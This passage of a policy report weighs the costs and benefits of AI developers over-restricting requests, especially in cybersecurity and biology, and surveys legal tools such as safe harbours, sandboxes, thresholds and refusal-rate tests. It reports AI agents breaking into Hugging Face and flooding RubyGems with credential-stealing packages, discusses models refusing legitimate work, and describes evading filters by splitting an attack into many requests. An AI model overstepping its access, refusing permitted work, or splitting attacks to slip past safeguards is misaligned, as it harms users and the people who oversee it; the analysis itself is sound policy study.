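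Governments take the first premise seriously. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. This is a forecast, though, and even a serious attack on a power station might not be a catastrophe. The premise also does little to show whether a particular request is dangerous. For example, a student who learns how a computer worm spread in 1988 is no closer to shutting down a power station.

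The second premise was truer of biology in June 2026 than in August, when Anthropic gave Fable 5 a more accurate biology classifier. A better classifier may help less in cybersecurity, because an attacker and the programmer who maintains the software can send the same code and ask the same question about it. To tell them apart, the AI developer would need to know who is asking.

Anthropic used its extra time to improve the biology classifier, which supports the third premise. But attackers' alternatives also improve during that time. Suppose an open model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's filters, matches the blocked model's capabilities after six months. The block then delays attackers by at most six months, and the public benefits only if defenders use that time to repair software. If the block also stops defenders, it wastes part of the delay. Anthropic avoided some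 of this waste by giving selected defenders Mythos 5, but that did not help small firms outside the group.

A temporary restriction can also last too long. The FREAK and Logjam attacks worked because many servers still accepted weak "export" keys 15 years after the United States stopped requiring them.

### Weighing harm prevented against protection lost

Suppose attackers use a model 100 times, causing 10 units of damage each time, and defenders use it 5,000 times, preventing 0.2 units each time. The defenders then prevent as much damage as the attackers cause, 1,000 units.

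The developer now blocks everyone. Attackers move 80 percent of their uses to another tool that works just as well, and defenders move half of theirs. The block stops 20 harmful uses and prevents 200 units of damage. It also stops 2,500 defensive uses, which would have prevented 500 units, so the public is 300 units worse off. If no attacker could switch, the block would prevent 1,000 units of damage and the public would be 500 units better off.

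If a is the share of attackers' uses that move elsewhere, the block breaks even when

1,000 × (1 − a) = 500

which gives a = 50 percent. The block does more good than harm only if attackers can move less than half of their uses.

A developer can usually block some uses and allow others. The next table divides the same uses by how dangerous a classifier rates them. In every row, half of the defenders' uses can move elsewhere.

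| Requests | Attackers' uses | Defenders' uses | Protection lost | Damage prevented if 80% of attackers' uses move | If 50% move | If none move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous | 60 | 500 | 50 | 120 | 300 | 600 |
| Doubtful | 30 | 1,500 | 150 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| Look harmless | 10 | 3,000 | 300 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |

A broad restriction can make AI safer than no restriction would, but less safe than a narrower one. If attackers could not switch to another system, a developer that blocked every request would improve safety by 500 units, but it would improve safety by 700 units if it let the harmless-looking requests through. Blocking those requests therefore does more harm than good even when no attacker can switch. Blocking dangerous-looking requests is still worthwhile if 80 percent of attackers' uses move elsewhere.

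The example assumes that the other tools work equally well. If they are only 60 percent as useful to attackers, the 80 uses that move to them cause 480 units of damage instead of 800. A total block then prevents 520 units of damage and does slightly more good than harm. But if defenders' replacements are also only 60 percent as useful, defenders lose 700 units of protection and the block again does more harm than good.

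A small chance of disaster can outweigh all these figures. Suppose each attacker's use also has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster that does 50 million units of damage. The average damage per use rises from 10 to 60 units, and a total block prevents 1,200 units even if 80 percent of the uses move elsewhere. But if each defensive use also reduces the chance of the same disaster by one in 100 million, its value rises from 0.2 to 0.7 units, and the block removes 1,750 units of protection. Nobody knows either probability well enough to settle the argument this way.

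### Where blocked attackers go

The best recent evidence on switching comes from the NCSC, which reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out a break-in largely by itself. Programmers originally wrote these frameworks to help organisations test their own defences. The agency said attackers had combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission in October.

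The classifiers on Claude and GPT do not affect an attacker who runs an open model on his own computer. Resellers, however, sell illicit access to models that a company runs, so its classifiers may still block their customers' requests. Those customers presumably pay because they find these models more useful than free ones. The NCSC's report therefore shows that many attackers have alternatives, but suggests that some still want the models that companies control.

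The report cannot show what share of attackers switch tools, because the NCSC learns about attackers who found a tool that worked but has no incident to investigate when someone gives up after a refusal. That share could be above or below the 50 percent at which the block in the example breaks even.

The NCSC also said that the frameworks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Blocking an AI model's help with such attacks achieves less than blocking a new ability would, because attackers could already do the same work by hand. It may still reduce the number of attacks, since AI makes the work faster and cheaper, and a criminal who can attack 1,000 companies for what ten used to cost will probably attack more of them.

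Attackers who switch to downloaded models also become harder to monitor. A company can record suspicious requests to its own model, close the account and tell the police, but it can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded model at home. For now, the frameworks create so much activity on the networks they attack that defenders can easily detect them, but the NCSC warned that future versions may be harder to detect.

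### What defenders lose

AI has already helped defenders a great deal. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large software makers did this while some leading models had wide safety margins, so the margins did not stop defensive work altogether. Some of these companies may have had access to less restricted models, which a hospital's two-person IT team would find harder to get.

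Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he predicts in Martin's (2026) *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that this imbalance will lead to more attacks. If he is right, each attacker gains more from a model than the average defender, which strengthens the case for restriction. But he blames the imbalance partly on automated defences that are still too immature to rely on, a problem that fewer refusals would not solve.

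Neither official counted the defenders whose requests a classifier had refused. The security experts who protested the June order also predicted harm without measuring it, so the claim that defenders lose more than attackers still rests largely on reasoning about who can switch. Defenders are probably slower to switch because they have to follow purchasing rules that criminals can ignore.

A classifier that flags too much can also make real attacks harder to find, because a company's investigators may miss a dangerous request if they have to read thousands of harmless ones. Reports that banks file defensively can make useful reports harder to find in the same way.

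### Hate crime after NetzDG

Strict rules for online platforms can prevent physical violence, as Germany's hate speech law, NetzDG, appears to have done. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) covers 10,080 incidents against refugees in Germany from 2016 to 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes. It compares towns by the number of residents who followed the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. These followers had seen more anti-refugee material, so a law that reduced it should have had more effect in towns with more of them.

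The law reduced anti-refugee incidents, though the effect was small. A town one standard deviation above another in AfD followers per person had a 1 percent larger fall in incidents. Before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in towns with many and few followers.

In a second test, the researchers combined figures from 21 other countries into a "synthetic Germany" whose hate crime rate matched Germany's before the law. After the law, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. This comparison is less certain because it depends on one country, and some other change in Germany after 2017 could explain part of the difference.

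The law probably made attacks harder to organise. Attacks by several people fell twice as much as attacks by one person, and surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees.

Tweets about refugees also became milder. Software rated each tweet for "toxicity", roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. The average rating fell by 19 percent among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic and by 5 percent among AfD followers. The 19 percent figure may be too high, because people chosen for an unusually angry period tend to calm down afterwards with or without the law. The 5 percent figure avoids this problem because the researchers did not choose AfD followers by tone.

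None of this shows that overcompliance prevented violence. NetzDG required networks to remove unlawful posts, including incitement to crime, and removing those may have been enough to disrupt the attackers. Networks also rejected most of the complaints they received in the law's first six months. The milder tone on Twitter could partly reflect the loss of lawful posts, since toxic posts can be legal. For example, the German for "I don't like refugees" has a toxicity rating of 0.41 out of 1, but it is legal to say in Germany. However, the study does not link the loss of such posts to the fall in violence.

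*Moderating Without Censuring*, by Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, presents the result as evidence that moderation can reduce hate without harming public debate. Their paper is more cautious, calling the policy implications "not entirely obvious" because any damage to free speech is harder to measure than hate crime.

The result may also apply poorly to AI, because switching social networks is harder than switching AI models. Someone who wants to recruit accomplices needs a site that many people use, so a small unregulated network is a poor substitute for Facebook. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the regulated platforms even gained 8.1 percent more users because of the law. An AI model is just as useful to an attacker if nobody else uses it.

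### Websites that moved overseas

American websites that carried advertisements for sex were able to move. In April 2018 the United States enacted FOSTA, which made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also removed some of websites' legal immunity for what their users post. Craigslist went further than the law required by closing its whole personals section, which many people had used to look for ordinary dates, within days of Congress passing the bill.

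Three years later Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the results. *Sex Trafficking* (2021) describes how FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage, the largest website for commercial sex, disrupted the market. Prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once, partly because older laws already worked. The New Republic quotes the GAO's explanation that evidence had become harder to collect because of "the relocation of platforms overseas", complicated payment systems and greater use of social media. Websites run from abroad can often ignore court orders that an American company would have to answer.

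It is unclear how much of this FOSTA caused. The authorities seized Backpage a few days before the president signed the law. Even without FOSTA, other website owners might have left because they expected to be next. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the review, told Filter that it might be premature to call such a new law useless.

Researchers also disagree about FOSTA's effect on violence against women. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law put sex workers at greater risk, because they lost websites they had used to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street. The wider argument relies partly on research linking the arrival of Craigslist's erotic services section in American cities to fewer killings of women. Critics dispute that link. Even if it is real, it concerns one website opening in the 2000s, and losing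 many websites in 2018 may not have had the opposite effect. Women who had regular clients by then may have managed without advertising, while others may have been worse off than before the websites existed.

FOSTA is a closer analogy than NetzDG for the situation of AI developers. Buyers and sellers of sex could follow a website to another country, just as attackers can move to an open model. In both cases, the authorities lose a company that could have given them evidence.

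### Testing for child abuse imagery

A broad prohibition can prevent developers from finding out whether their models are safe. A tester can only check whether an image generator will make sexual images of children by trying to make it do so. If the safeguards fail, the tester may have committed a serious crime. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, says this risk makes testing difficult (IWF, 2025).

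Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, similarly wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested models for this material, as well as for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Avoiding a test is overcompliance only if the test would have been lawful, and Hanson did not say how often it would have been. Either way, a developer that skips the test cannot tell whether its safeguards work.

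Britain has created a way to remove this risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences. An authorisation can carry conditions and fees, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until the minister has made regulations and authorised those testers. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

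The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model that someone has adapted to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and "will not criminalise AI developers". The testing power would also let authorised organisations possess such a model to study what it can do. Without an exception like this, a law against dangerous models would also deny access to people researching how to stop them.

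The United States has no equivalent. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers want Congress to create a safe harbour for such tests. One of them, Riana Pfefferkorn, repeated the call in *The New York Times* after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Newser, she compared the problem to one security researchers faced until 2022, when the Justice Department adopted a policy protecting those who look for software flaws in good faith.

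Legal risk may not be the only reason developers test too little. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the IWF argues that allowing tests is not the same as requiring them. Britain could soon provide evidence. If developers apply for authorisation and begin tests they had avoided, the law was probably holding them back. If few apply, they may have had other reasons for not testing, or found the conditions too burdensome.

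### Outside evaluators

Independent researchers face an additional risk because the company whose model they test can close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of service. Suppose a university researcher sends a chatbot 500 differently worded requests for fraudulent emails to test whether it will write them. The company's monitoring software flags her as a fraudster, and the company closes her account halfway through the test. A developer that fears liability for misuse has reason to close accounts like hers more quickly, which can keep people outside the company from learning how often its safeguards fail.

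In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask developers for two commitments. The legal one would protect researchers from legal action by the company if they act in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. The technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues think it most important that companies not have "sole discretion" to decide what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time. With that discretion, a company embarrassed by a finding could decide afterwards that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

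Developers reasonably worry about such promises, since a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Disclosure practices help distinguish the two, because a real researcher reports what she finds. But the company sees the report only after the test, when a criminal would already have the emails he wanted.

Legal protection has advanced slowly since 2024. In October of that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harms. It thought many of their difficulties came from companies' terms of service and account rules, which an exemption would not change. The new British power covers sexual and obscene material, so it would not protect a researcher who tests for fraud or hacking. The Justice Department's 2022 policy guides federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from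 suing or closing an account.

### Cybersecurity and biology

The four factors in the table below determine how much a wide margin is worth, and most of them differ between cybersecurity and biology.

| Factor | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs besides a model | A computer and a target | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| Worst plausible harm | Long failures of power, hospitals or payments | A pandemic |
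| Speed of repair | Often days, once someone has found the flaw | Months or years for a new vaccine |
| How easily defenders can prove who they are | Hard for volunteers and small firms | Easier for staff of known laboratories |

A cyberattacker who loses access to one AI model can connect another to the same hacking framework and continue, but a biological attack also requires a laboratory and the skill to use one, which another model cannot supply. In biology, a refusal matters most when the attacker has some equipment but too little experience, for example to work out why an experiment failed. An expert may not need the model, and a complete beginner may fail even with its help.

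A biological attacker may still be able to switch models. Textbooks and papers already contain much of the relevant knowledge, and an open model could answer some of the questions that Fable 5 refuses. The NCSC might one day count how many hackers switched models after a refusal, but there are too few known biological attacks to do the same for biology. The case for a wider margin in biology therefore depends mainly on how severe and irreversible the harm could be, and only partly on substitution.

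The severity of the possible harm justifies a wide margin around work on dangerous pathogens, but not around all of biology. Most people who ask a chatbot about biology are more like the clinic worker asking about a blood test than the researcher who grows viruses. Their questions belong in the row for harmless-looking requests in the table of blocked requests, where even stopping every attacker did not make up for the protection lost. Anthropic's August update set roughly this boundary.

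Identity checks are also more practical in biology than in software security. A virologist usually works for an institution that can confirm her job and already controls access to her laboratory. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for him. If a developer gave access only to verified experts, the virologist could keep working, but the volunteer would have to use a weaker model to search for the same flaws as attackers.

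## How rules can be drafted to limit over-restriction

A legislature has to decide how many distinctions a law will draw, and whether to draw them in advance or leave them to a court. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, calls a law a rule if its content is set in advance and a standard if a court supplies the content afterwards. A list of chemicals that factories may not release into a river is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard, because nobody knows exactly which chemicals it covers until a court decides. Settling more in advance makes a law less ambiguous, while drawing more distinctions makes it less blunt. A ban on releasing any chemical would be clear but blunt, because it would cover harmless chemicals too.

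Rules cost more to write than standards, because someone must first study what is being regulated, such as chemicals, but they are cheaper to follow. Kaplow expects rules to deter fewer people from harmless activity and more from harmful activity. A rule is written once but saves money each time someone applies it, so rules suit common conduct and standards suit rare conduct. If a regulator spent €3 million defining which hiring tools an AI law covers, and the definition cut each employer's legal bill from €20,000 to €2,000, the total savings would exceed the regulator's cost once 167 employers had used it.

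The small number of companies training the most capable AI models is the weaker argument for standards, because each company decides millions of times a day whether to answer a request, and many of the requests are alike. The stronger argument is that the technology changes quickly. Kaplow answers that legislatures can revise rules, as they constantly revise tax codes, although a rule is worth less if people expect it to change soon.

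### Numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold makes clear who has to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate these figures before training starts, so a university laboratory with a small model can tell that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer.

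A threshold that exempts small firms helps only people who know about it. In the experiment with managers, planned AI use fell mainly at small firms, even though the proposed American law would probably have exempted most of them.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. LawAI, which has proposed amendments to California's SB 53, expects more efficient training to produce models that fall below the law's threshold but are more capable than today's best. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by an equally capable model trained with a quarter of that, which the law would not cover.

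In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible was above California's threshold. LawAI therefore wants developers of frontier models to report serious incidents involving any of their models, whatever the model's size.

The EU treats its threshold as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as dangerous or change the threshold. This ties the law more closely to actual danger, but a developer just below the threshold can't be certain of being exempt.

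### Official guidance

Guidance can quickly end overcompliance when a firm is holding back only because it is uncertain, as when IEEE readmitted reviewers from Huawei after receiving guidance. But guidance usually carries less legal weight than the law it explains. LawAI notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models bind neither companies nor courts. The guidelines still matter a great deal, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

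Guidance can also widen a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a model hacking a company without damaging equipment might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. LawAI thinks OpenAI may have left this incident unreported partly because the duty to report is unclear. If so, clearer guidance would reduce undercompliance.

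Kaplow argues that once officials know a question is important, waiting to answer it often brings little new information and leaves everyone uncertain in the meantime. Europe's experience with technical standards supports this. The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows a "harmonised standard", a technical document from the European standards bodies. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models.

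Companies can also capture guidance, because they gain from lenient answers and regulators need their expertise. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners raises this concern. A paper in LawAI's collection argues that dependence on industry corrupts licensing and regulation generally, and that it is better to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. But such liability can also lead to overcompliance when developers earn little from each useful answer. Regulators can limit capture more directly by publishing drafts and asking people harmed by refusals, such as independent security researchers, to comment on them.

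### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives a firm more certainty than guidance because the law itself protects firms that meet its conditions. American health privacy rules contain a simple one, which lets a hospital tell when it has removed enough information from patient records to share them without treating them as personal data. To qualify, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and exact dates of treatment, and must not know that the remaining details could identify anyone.

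The safe harbour can also lead hospitals to protect some records too little and delete too much from others. Once a hospital has removed the 18 listed identifiers, it has little legal reason to check whether a very rare diagnosis could still identify a patient. It may also delete dates that researchers need, because the alternative, an expert's assessment of the actual risk, is more expensive and less certain.

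A safe harbour is more likely to cause over-blocking if its conditions penalise firms only for blocking too little, as those in American copyright law do. A safe harbour for AI developers could instead require them to limit both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

The EU makes a weaker promise to AI developers who sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The European Parliament timeline notes that the code brings no presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard. Signatories get "increased trust" from the Commission, according to LawAI. A cautious lawyer will value that trust less than immunity, but the limited promise leaves the Commission free to act if the code proves too weak.

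Some safe harbours reward firms for finding their own mistakes. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing, and gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. LawAI suggests a similar protection for AI developers that report incidents, modelled on one in aviation. An American pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation. The protection excludes deliberate violations, so that people can't break a rule on purpose and then avoid the penalty by reporting it.

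### Exemptions and general licences

Exemptions narrow a broad rule. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. Earlier exemptions varied between sets of sanctions, and many sets had none. Later that month the US Treasury issued matching general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions can use without applying for permission.

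The resolution made the law clearer for aid organisations, but they still report refused and delayed payments. Cost may be part of the problem, because an exemption does not pay for a bank's checks. A certificate that banks could safely rely on would help more, though criminals would also try to obtain one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits AI systems that generate child abuse imagery or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It exempts developers whose models are merely technically capable of producing such images. Developers break the law if they market a system intended for that purpose, or if their system foreseeably and repeatedly produces the images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

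The explanatory text lists uses that remain lawful, including clothes try-on services, non-realistic art and, with the patient's consent, medical simulations. It also allows testers to check for child abuse imagery where national law gives them a defence. The list of lawful uses makes overcompliance easier to recognise, for example when a model refuses to illustrate a breast examination for a medical textbook. But developers still have to judge which safeguards are "reasonable", and blocking all nudity is an easy way to avoid that judgement. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know how they will respond.

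Another change addresses a complaint from small European companies that they did not know how to test for ethnic bias when privacy law restricts data on ethnicity. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. The European Union has extended the permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI. The extension covers only processing that is "strictly necessary", so a nervous company may still decide not to test.

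### Duties against over-removal

A firm may still over-block under a clear and narrow rule if it is penalized for letting harmful material through but not for blocking lawful material. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive is meant to correct this imbalance. It makes large content-sharing platforms liable for users' infringements unless they make best efforts to obtain permission and to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. It also forbids them from blocking lawful uploads, such as parodies, through these efforts.

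Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the part of Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive that leads platforms to use filters. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court upheld it because the article contained enough protection for users. The court also held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression. Article 17 requires platforms only to make their best efforts to keep infringing works out, but it requires them to ensure that lawful uploads stay available. Outsiders can rarely see what a filter blocks, so it is hard to tell how far platforms have complied.

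Germany set numerical limits for part of this protection. A platform must generally leave an upload online during a dispute if the upload combines less than half of someone else's work with other material and uses no more than 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. A filter can apply these limits without assessing whether an upload is parody, but they are crude, because a 15-second clip can show the only goal of a football match.

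The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they removed content, accept free complaints for at least six months and involve a person in deciding them. Users can then go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, although its decisions do not bind the platform. Unlike an American counter-notice, the complaint does not require users to give their home address to the person who accused them.

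US copyright law lets people sue anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice. The voting-machine maker Diebold paid $125,000 in 2004 after a court found that it had misused the law against people who published its internal emails. Such cases are rare because an honest mistake is a defence and most uploaders lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music in 2007 over a takedown notice for her 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and the case did not settle until 2018.

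None of these measures helps people whose questions a chatbot refuses. Individual appeals would work poorly for chatbots, because most people would rephrase the question or open another chatbot before anyone had read their complaint. A limit on the overall refusal rate would work better, provided the regulator chose the test questions. China's technical standard sets such a limit at 5 percent, but lets the company choose the questions.

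### Graded penalties

Penalties that rise with the seriousness of a violation give firms less reason to fear small violations. In the economic models, such penalties can remove the effect of uncertainty altogether, but experience with sanctions law suggests that grading penalties is not enough. Since 2009, OFAC's guidelines have tied penalties to the seriousness of the violation and reduced them for firms that report themselves. Banks still dropped whole groups of customers, probably in part because they had seen BNP Paribas receive an enormous fine, and an occasional fine of that size can influence firms more than years of moderate ones.

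The AI Act also adjusts its maximum fines to the size of the firm. For most violations, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists milder penalties among the relief now extended to somewhat larger firms. If regulators set fines too low, companies may ignore the law, as many employers may have done under New York City's rules on hiring software.

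### Sandboxes and staged permission

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under official supervision and can ask what the law requires before launching it. Under the AI Act, regulators can't fine the company for violating the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company must still compensate anyone it harms.

EU countries now have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox each, a year later than the AI Act originally required. The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox that gives smaller firms priority, and it lets more companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

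Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial start-ups in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised more capital after entering it. This suggests admission reassured investors, but it doesn't show that the firms became less likely to overcomply. Sandboxes also admit few firms, and a regulator's advice to one participant helps other companies only if the regulator publishes it. Participants may resist publication because it could reveal their plans.

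Staged permission suits cases where the law is clear but a product's safety is unknown. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

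Staged approval avoids a choice between a ban and full approval, and the company knows in advance what it must do to reach the next stage. OpenAI had no such schedule when it limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors, which is tolerable for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, doctors would have about a 39 percent chance of seeing one by the 500th patient.

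### The law in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would have applied. According to White & Case, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices.

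Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, and the ninth is the new ban on sexual imagery. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

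The Omnibus also clarifies which AI systems count as a "safety component", one of the terms that confused BMW. According to the Omnibus, the old definition risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason. Now a system counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Tools meant only for convenience, efficiency or assistance don't count. A company could try to escape the rules by calling a steering aid a comfort feature, but White & Case reads the exemption as covering only systems whose failure would not endanger anyone.

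Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gave itself more time. This seems too harsh on the new definition, which should remove some harmless systems from the strictest rules. The criticism is fairer when applied to the delays, because companies now have longer to prepare but most of the standards for doing so are still missing.

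US federal AI law still consists mostly of proposals. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to disclose information, report incidents and submit to outside audits. AI regulation was still on the Democrats' agenda in December, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) shows.

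*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Under a single national law, companies would no longer have to follow the strictest state's rules. But a duty of care is a standard, and losing permission to release a model is a very large penalty, so without detailed guidance developers would have good reason to overcomply.

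California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines four kinds of reportable "critical safety incident". Three require physical harm. The fourth covers deception by a model, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI objects that a developer can't make that judgement with confidence, and wants California to list observable events instead, such as a model escaping its developer's controls. Executive order N-9-26 has directed state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition.

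Other states are considering liability laws. A New Jersey bill would let the attorney general seek large penalties when an AI system does something criminal. Bills in New York and Rhode Island would in some cases hold a developer responsible no matter how careful it had been. Under such a law, a developer wouldn't have to guess what "reasonable care" means, but it would have a strong reason to refuse requests whose legality depends on facts it can't check.

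### Redrafting an ambiguous rule

These devices can improve the invented rule against AI-assisted hacking:

> A developer must not provide material help with a cyberattack. The fine is 5 percent of yearly revenue.

A revised version might read:

> 1. A developer must take reasonable measures to stop its AI system from helping anyone enter, disrupt or damage a computer system without its operator's permission.
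> 2. Help counts only if it goes substantially beyond what freely available tools provide.
> 3. A developer has taken reasonable measures if its system passes the regulator's current test and the developer corrects reported failures within 30 days. The test measures both harmful requests answered and legitimate requests refused.
> 4. The fine is up to 5 percent of yearly revenue, depending on the seriousness of the failure and the harm it was likely to cause.
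> 5. The regulator must update the test every year.

| Change | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Defines a cyberattack by the operator's permission | Doubt about lawful security work | Attackers can lie about permission |
| Requires reasonable measures | Punishment for every wrong answer | Some harmful answers go unpunished |
| Compares help with free tools | Refusal of common knowledge | The rule loosens as free tools improve |
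| Adds a test with two measures | Doubt about "reasonable", and the incentive to refuse everything | Developers may do only what the test rewards |
| Grades the fine | Fear of small mistakes | Less deterrence if fines are too low |
| Updates the test yearly | Ageing | Work for the regulator and a new target for developers |

Under the revised rule, the student who asks how a computer worm spread in 1988 gets an answer, because any library could provide it. The shop owner can test her own login page. The hospital technician can check the infusion pumps because the hospital operates them, even though the manufacturer owns the software. A criminal can still pose as the technician, but the developer is not liable every time someone deceives the system this way.

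Suppose the regulator's test includes both harmful and legitimate requests. To pass, a system may answer at most 2 percent of the harmful requests and refuse at most 5 percent of the legitimate ones. A system that refuses everything fails. A system that answers 1 percent of the harmful requests and refuses 12 percent of the legitimate ones also fails, so its developer has to make the classifier more accurate or narrow the safety margin.

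The regulator has to decide openly how many harmful answers to accept, which officials may find uncomfortable. If no existing system can meet the limits, the safe harbour protects nobody and developers must guess what "reasonable" means, but limits that every system already meets give developers no legal reason to improve.

Some vagueness makes the rule harder to evade. The regulator can publish the scoring method and practice questions but keep the real questions secret, so that developers can't train their systems to recognise them. Leaving "substantially" vague also helps, because an attacker could split a break-in into 50 requests, each for something a free tool could do. If a court had to judge each answer separately, all 50 would be lawful. The vaguer wording lets a court consider them together, but developers will probably refuse some harmless requests because they can't be sure where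 "substantially" begins.
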